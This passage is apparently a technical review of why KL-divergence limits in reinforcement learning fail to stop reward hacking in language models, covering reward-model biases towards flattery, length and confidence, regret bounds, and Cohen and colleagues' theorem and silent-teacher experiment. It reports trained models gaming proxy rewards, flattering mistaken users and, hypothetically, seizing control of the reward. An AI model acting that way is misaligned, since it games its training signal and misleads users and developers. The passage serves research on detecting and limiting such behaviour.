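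Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. When the reward for a new experience differs from the agent's prediction, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the return that the agent currently predicts. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. However, it needs initial data free of reward hacking, and without pretraining on that data it did no better than ordinary training.

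### Limits for language-model agents

Recent work on long runs mostly concerns trust regions, which limit the distance from the policy that generated the training samples. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the classical bound on the error in the estimated improvement grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats each, the bound is 1,677, although the reward can never exceed 1. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about total variation, but these are still too large to guarantee anything in this example.

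Their bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which can be large even when the average is small. If two policies differ by 1 nat only in a context that arises once in a million answers, the average KL is a millionth of a nat. Their method therefore ignores a whole answer during training if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds the limit.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set stricter divergence limits on early tokens because a change there affects everything that follows. They also cap the weighted average divergence of the text so far, so large changes to early tokens leave less room for later changes. Their method had the best average accuracy among those they compared on three years of a mathematics competition, but they did not test it on agents.

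*RTPO* (2026) points out that once a tool-using agent's early actions change, the later turns in old samples may come from states that the current policy would no longer reach, and limits on individual tokens do not correct this. *TeamTR* (2026) addresses the same problem in teams of language models by collecting new samples between updates, so that each update uses states that the partly updated team reaches. In its mathematics tests, teams scored 68.3 with no trust region, 80.7 with only a fixed KL penalty and 84.9 with only an adaptive one.

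The total distance from the starting model can be very large. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured it on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the starting model, the average negative log-probability was only slightly higher for the trained model's individual actions (12.20) than for the starting model's own (10.25). But over a whole successful run by the trained model, the log density ratio reached about 228 nats. At a KL of 228 nats, the σ√(2K) limit would allow the average error to rise by 21σ.

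This training improved the agents' abilities, and the experiment did not involve reward hacking. In a separate test on a simple navigation game, the trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of ordinary states. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, it succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the starting model. A KL budget strict enough to give a useful guarantee over a whole run could therefore prevent a lot of legitimate learning.

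The reference policy may also be a poor guide in unfamiliar states. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference policy that is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. In situations unlike its data, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take. An agent can then take those actions with only a modest increase in KL divergence. The paper proves that KL limits become unreliable for sufficiently advanced agents in this setting. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the exact failure, but they found some evidence in a fine-tuned language model that the result could matter in practice.

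## Whether a small divergence shows that the proxy can be trusted

Developers often treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the proxy reward is still reliable. As Ackermann and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, a reward model trained on the reference policy's outputs stays accurate as long as the policy stays close to that reference. Written out, the argument is:

1. The reward model is accurate on the reference policy's outputs.
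2. A small KL divergence means that the trained policy's outputs resemble the reference policy's.
3. The reward model is therefore accurate on the trained policy's outputs too.

The conclusion can fail even if both premises are true. Heavy-tailed errors can dominate the average after a tiny change in the policy, and the reward model's data may hardly cover the outputs that became more common. The premises are also open to doubt.

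### Biases in ordinary answers

Reward models have consistent biases even on ordinary answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four of them close to the best available. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, was 70.1%. For each model, the team chose questions where it scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With this change, the models favoured the user's wrong suggestion on 23.7% to 63.3% of these questions. The model at the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard did so on 30.8%.

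All five models also tended to score a confident wrong answer above the same answer with doubt expressed. Their length biases varied more. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being long.

Amplifying a bias like this takes little KL divergence, because the reference policy already produces the favoured answers often. Suppose this policy agrees with mistaken users half the time, and the reward model scores agreement higher by β. Tilting then raises agreement to 73%, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. If the reference policy agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward difference would raise agreement to 2.7%.

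A small divergence also allows a large change in length. If the logarithm of answer length is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy can double its typical length with a divergence of about 0.96 nats. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Another method raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length, so better answers did not require the extra text.

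Shapira and colleagues measured the preference for agreement more directly. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-n to answers from a separate language model. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and less common on the others. They used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so style may explain some of the gap in scores. But every selected answer came from the reference policy, so unfamiliar outputs cannot explain the increase in agreement.

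### Low average error and high regret

Limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, where regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best available. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) proved this, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Fluri and colleagues also showed that regularising the policy, as a KL penalty does, can fail to prevent high regret.

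An example shows how this can happen under a KL penalty. Suppose the true and proxy rewards are both 0 for every answer, except for one bad kind with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of s. If the reference policy gives bad answers with probability p, tilting makes them half of all answers when s = β log((1 − p)/p). The table uses β = 0.1.

| Reference probability of a bad answer | Proxy reward s | Average error under the reference policy | KL (nats) |
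|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.0017 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001% | 1.38 | 0.0000024 | 6.2 |

In every row, the trained policy has an average true reward of −0.5, although a policy that avoided bad answers would have 0. This loss can occur with an average error as small as we like, if the bad answers are rare enough. For a fixed reference policy with a finite number of possible answers, a small enough error would rule out the loss, but that error could be far too small to verify. The table also shows that a KL limit restrains common faults least. A test on 1,000 answers would include about 100 bad answers in the first row, but probably none in the last.

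### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who find a bias can correct the reward, but training may then exploit a different error. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.02, using the reward model that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward and ran four random seeds at each of three strengths. The average answer was 204 tokens with no length penalty and 170 with the strongest one. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 over the same range, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so developers using only that test would not have seen the decline.

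Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed distribution of test answers can certify that a correction worked, even if the testers know the true reward. Their proof keeps the test answers fixed and varies the reference policy, so that the same correction succeeds with some reference policies and does harm with others. The reference policy can't be varied this way if the test answers come from it. For a single prompt, the joint distribution of proxy and true rewards under that policy then determines how tilting changes the true reward. Accuracy on a public benchmark, whose answers come from other models, is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's outputs.

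### When the reference policy already behaves badly

KL divergence measures distance from the reference policy, whether or not that policy behaves well. The tilting formula shows what this means for any two answers:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × exp((U(y₁) − U(y₂))/β).

If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the first ratio is 1, and the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more common. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, uses this identity to explain how reward hacking can occur despite a KL penalty. Suppose a reference policy chooses evenly between a truthful reply and a flattering one, and the proxy scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the flattering reply becomes about 148 times as common as the truthful one. The KL divergence is only 0.65 nats, and even a policy that always flattered would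 reach just 0.69.

The identity also shows how a KL penalty can suppress good behaviour. If two answers have the same proxy reward but the reference policy rarely gives one of them, that answer stays rare however good it is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a related problem in simulated training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the share of exploits. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of accepted answers.

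### Imitating a trusted policy in unfamiliar situations

A trained policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator of trustworthy people and still diverge greatly from the people themselves, because the imitator cannot rule out everything they would never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, while the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time but otherwise matches the person. If the trained policy is identical to the imitator, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero. KL(person‖imitator) is also only 0.005 nats, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

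Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator. It considers every computable way of predicting the next action, gives a program of length L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and updates these weights on a record of trusted behaviour. Their theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds any chosen target below the maximum, and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most proportional to

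Δ = d + ℓ(U) + ℓ(E) + ℓ(s).

Here ℓ(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U is the proxy reward, and d is a constant. We write s for the target reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.

The proof takes any program in the imitator's mixture and changes it so that, after E, it searches for a policy that beats the target and follows that policy. The change adds at most Δ bits, so the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. Since E has never happened, both programs predicted the past equally well, and the data leave their relative weights unchanged. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring policy at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its prediction, so the log density ratio for everything the agent does afterwards is at most Δ log 2 nats.

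If Δ were 100 bits, this would be about 69 nats, far above the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for short continuations. But the limit does not grow with the length of the run, so an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token could reach 69 nats after about 6,900 tokens. More training data hardly helps either, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

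The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists near the imitator, but not that training would find it. The danger also depends on the separate assumption that policies with nearly maximal proxy reward are harmful, for example because they seize control of the reward. Finally, the theorem treats the imitator as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which no real language model is.

To test whether part of the argument applies in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model. The team built the KL limit into the policy's architecture, so the agent's divergence from the reference policy could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of up to 256 tokens.

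The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had gone silent, staying silent added almost no KL. A limit of 20 nats was enough for an agent to switch to silence near the start of the conversation, while agents limited to 10 nats did so less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations, the average KL per token was lower, but the share of empty replies was about the same for the 10-nat agents and higher for the 20-nat agents.

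Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would be this silent in even one in 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰) real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the agents were further from human teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour while keeping the KL divergence from the imitator small, but it does not test whether the highest-scoring policies are simple in general.

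One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three predictors give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. If the set includes the true model of the trusted person, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

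### Limiting damage without certifying the reward

One reply to these objections is that a KL limit is meant to bound the damage if the reward is wrong, not to show that the reward is right. An outcome that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation.

For outcomes that are rare but possible under the reference policy, the protection depends heavily on the KL budget. The table shows the highest probability that a policy within each budget could give to a disaster that the reference policy causes once in a million attempts.

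| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |

A KL limit is a reasonable defence against moderate harm, but a weak one against rare disasters unless the limit is very small. It bounds the damage equally for an excellent proxy and a useless one, so staying within the limit is no evidence of which one a developer has. Even under a very small limit, the true reward rises only if it is positively correlated with the proxy under the reference policy, and developers have to measure that correlation separately.

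A KL penalty may do little to limit reward hacking in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a larger gold judge, was similar at every weight. A much stronger penalty might have prevented it, but the policy would have learned less.

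### The size of the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues propose using the size of the gradient during training as a different warning sign. They reason that true quality should change only gradually between similar answers, so a reward model that gives two nearly identical answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a narrow peak of the proxy reward produces many such pairs, and a large gradient is a sign that the proxy reward changes sharply between similar answers. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which does not hold for text, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

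In one run on Reddit summaries, researchers reset the reference policy several times. The gradient jumped after each reset and then shrank. As it shrank, so did the reward model's error on the current policy's answers, measured with a gold model. In a mathematics run with a weak model as judge, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge.

The gradient can also be used as a penalty. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on general instructions, with each method at its best penalty strength.

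| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so any bias it has could raise both the proxy reward and the win rate. The mathematics runs described earlier avoid this problem. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the weak judge, accuracy was 67.8% under the gradient penalty and 55.5% under the KL penalty.

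A reward can be inaccurate even where its gradient is small. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong in a flat region, though they did not observe this. If every sampled answer uses the same exploit and gets the same score, no answer scores above average, so the estimated gradient is zero. A reward that consistently favours flattery could also be smooth.

### Disagreement between reward models

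Reward models often disagree about outputs unlike their training data, so disagreement can indicate where a score is unreliable. Coste and colleagues used disagreement to lower the reward. GARDO instead uses it to select which outputs receive a KL penalty.

He and colleagues rank each image within its batch using the proxy and two other reward models. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but 30% and 40% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.60. The method applies the penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the total. It also resets the reference policy periodically and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

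The team tested the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two proxies, one for rendering text correctly and one for following instructions about objects. HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, provided a separate measure of quality.

| Training | Text proxy | HPSv3 after text training | Object proxy | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
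| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full method | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty kept nearly all of the proxy gain and avoided much of the loss in quality. But the HPSv3 score was highest with an ordinary KL penalty on every image, and after object training the full method scored below the original model. The claim by He and colleagues that penalising about 10% of images is enough to prevent reward hacking is therefore too strong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selecting images, because the selective method resets the reference and uses β = 0.04, while the ordinary penalty uses 0.01. Two of the paper's other "unseen" quality measures are the same models that choose which images to penalise.

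Selective penalties may help most when improvement requires unfamiliar outputs. After training on images of one to nine objects, the generator drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time with the full method, 27% with an ordinary penalty of 0.01 and 9% with one of 0.04.

Disagreement between reward models reveals only errors that they do not share. The five models that Fein and colleagues tested had length biases in different directions, so comparing an old model with a new one could expose those biases. But all five favoured users' false suggestions and penalised doubt, so they could agree closely on those answers and all be wrong.

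### Checking the trained policy's own answers

Judging the trained policy's outputs is a more direct test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testers who know which unwanted features to track can tell whether a correction to the reward worked by measuring those features and the true reward on policies trained before and after the correction. They recommend running best-of-n or a short training run, ideally with at least two reference policies, and measuring length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported all the evidence needed.

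Such a test needs fresh judgements from people or a reliable checker, and it becomes more precise as they judge more answers. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large decline in quality but not to rule out rare failures.
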